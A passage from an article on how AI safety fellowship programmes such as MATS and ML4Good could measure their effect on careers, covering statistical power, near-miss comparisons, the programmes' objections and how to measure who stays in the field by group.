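| 40% | 50% | about 385 |
| 40% | 60% | about 95 |
| 40% | 70% | about 40 |

With 63 people in each group per round, MATS would need two rounds to detect a rise from 40% to 60%, and about six to detect a rise to 50%. A single round would miss a true 10-point rise about four times out of five. A small study that finds no significant effect is therefore not evidence that a programme fails. MATS could still publish the estimate with its margin of error, and later rounds would narrow that margin.

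Near-miss studies need considerably more people than lotteries because acceptance and score are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. Thomas-Walters proposes combining data from several programmes, which would show whether fellowships work on average but not which ones work best.

Most programmes for underrepresented groups have too few participants for their effects to be measured. Athena takes 13 fellows a round, so it would need 30 rounds to reach 385 participants. Magnify Mentoring had 203 mentees in 2024–25, so it could reach 385 in two years if it had enough suitable applicants for a control group.

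### Replies from MATS

Kidd said MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that speed is easy to study, because researchers can compare how long fellows and near-misses (applicants who narrowly missed a place) take to find their first job. If fellows take six months on average and near-misses take 14, the programme has gained eight months of work per person, even if equal numbers end up in the field. Evaluators therefore need to record when people start work as well as whether they do.

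He also said that mentors, not MATS staff, choose the fellows. Mentors volunteer their time, good ones are scarcer than good applicants, and they might leave if MATS assigned them people they didn't want. This is a good reason not to randomise the whole applicant pool, but mentors would give up much less control if fellows were drawn at random from applicants they had already approved. A study of past applicants would require nothing from mentors.

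Kidd also objects on grounds of time. He thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. But that much time has already passed for fellows who finished in 2024 and for the people who narrowly missed joining them. Thomas-Walters argued that urgency is a reason to study past cohorts, since doing so delays nobody.

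Kidd's strongest point is about rare successes. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said it would not exist without MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS figure that 10% of alumni from before 2025 founded an AI safety organisation. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to detect a rise in the founding rate from 5% to 10%, and it would still count a major institute and a failed start-up equally. Interviews with founders and their first funders are probably more informative about such outcomes.

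He added that nobody can directly observe the real goal, reducing existential risk, and that simpler measures may mislead. This is true, but the same problem applies to the employment rates MATS already publishes. A comparison group would make those rates more informative, though it would not show whether the jobs reduce risk.

Another commenter pointed out that selection can be useful too, because employers save time when a fellowship has already found good candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers how much they would otherwise have spent on the search. Fellowships could therefore be worth some of their cost even if they taught nothing, but this would do little for capable people they rejected.

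### ML4Good's impact assessment

The article immediately prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond, the full cost per outcome and a discussion of its limitations. Very few of the 17 programmes publish any of these.

ML4Good's alumni survey has no comparison group, though ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before the survey but after the courses had taken place. This is better than choosing them after seeing the answers, but organisers who have watched their students' careers for a year may already know which measures will show good results.

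ML4Good could run a near-miss study more easily than most programmes. For each course, it typically receives 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 people and accepts about 20. It runs around 12 courses a year, so roughly 240 people take part annually and another 240 are turned away after an interview. Twenty courses would provide about 400 people in each group. Looking up all 800 would take about 200 hours, at 15 minutes per person.

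### Adding people or moving them

Even a perfect study of participants' careers can't show whether the field has gained anyone. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds someone to the field only if that person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have hired someone equally good instead.

Opinions differ on how often employers would have found someone else. *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* describes organisations competing for a small pool of qualified people and often wanting more names than its author can suggest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* places the worst shortages among senior researchers, managers and grantmakers. A programme that helps a junior researcher get a popular job may therefore not increase the number of people working in the field, while one that finds an experienced manager for a post that has been empty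 for a year probably does.

If the goal is a more balanced field, a diversity programme can succeed by changing who gets jobs, even if the total number of researchers stays the same. Suppose 20 graduates of a women's fellowship work in AI safety, and 12 of them would have got there through another programme. The other eight got jobs that would otherwise have gone to five men and three women. The fellowship could report 20 women working in the field, but it has added only five and has not increased the total number of researchers.

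Employers could help measure a programme's effect. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, after each hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Also recording the runner-up's gender and country would show whether a programme had changed the makeup of the staff. Programmes could also ask applicants where else they applied, and follow up with those who went elsewhere.

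### Measuring who stays, and for which groups

A programme does little to change the makeup of the field if many of the women it places leave their jobs within a year. But the share of placed people who stay is a misleading measure of its effect. Suppose 100 women take part in a programme and 100 similar women don't.

| | Took part | Did not take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found a job in the field | 30 | 15 |
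| Still there three years later | 24 | 14 |
| Share of those hired who stayed | 80% | 93% |
| Share of all 100 | 24% | 14% |

The programme left the field with ten more women, but it looks harmful when judged by the share of hired women who stayed, because it helped some women into jobs that didn't suit them. Evaluators should instead divide the number who stayed by the number who started, including those who dropped out or never found a job.

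Organisers also need to record, for each group, at least who applied, started, finished and found a job, what kind of job it was, how long it took to find, and how long they stayed. They need to record research posts, operations posts and further training places separately. Malengo's results are a reason to ask about harassment as well, because employment records would not reveal it.

Looking people up online could distort comparisons between groups. Women who change their surname are harder to trace, as are people in countries where few researchers use LinkedIn. If evaluators counted everyone they couldn't find as having left the field, they would understate those groups' success. A short email asking only for a person's current job could fill most of these gaps.

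Few programmes will be large enough to show that they help one group more than another. To detect a difference between a 10-point gain for men and a 20-point gain for women, starting from 40%, a trial would need about 1,500 men and 1,500 women, four times as many people as detecting the men's gain alone would take. Small programmes can still record the same outcomes in the same way and publish figures combined over several years. Combining the figures would also protect participants' privacy when a cohort has only two or three people from one group.
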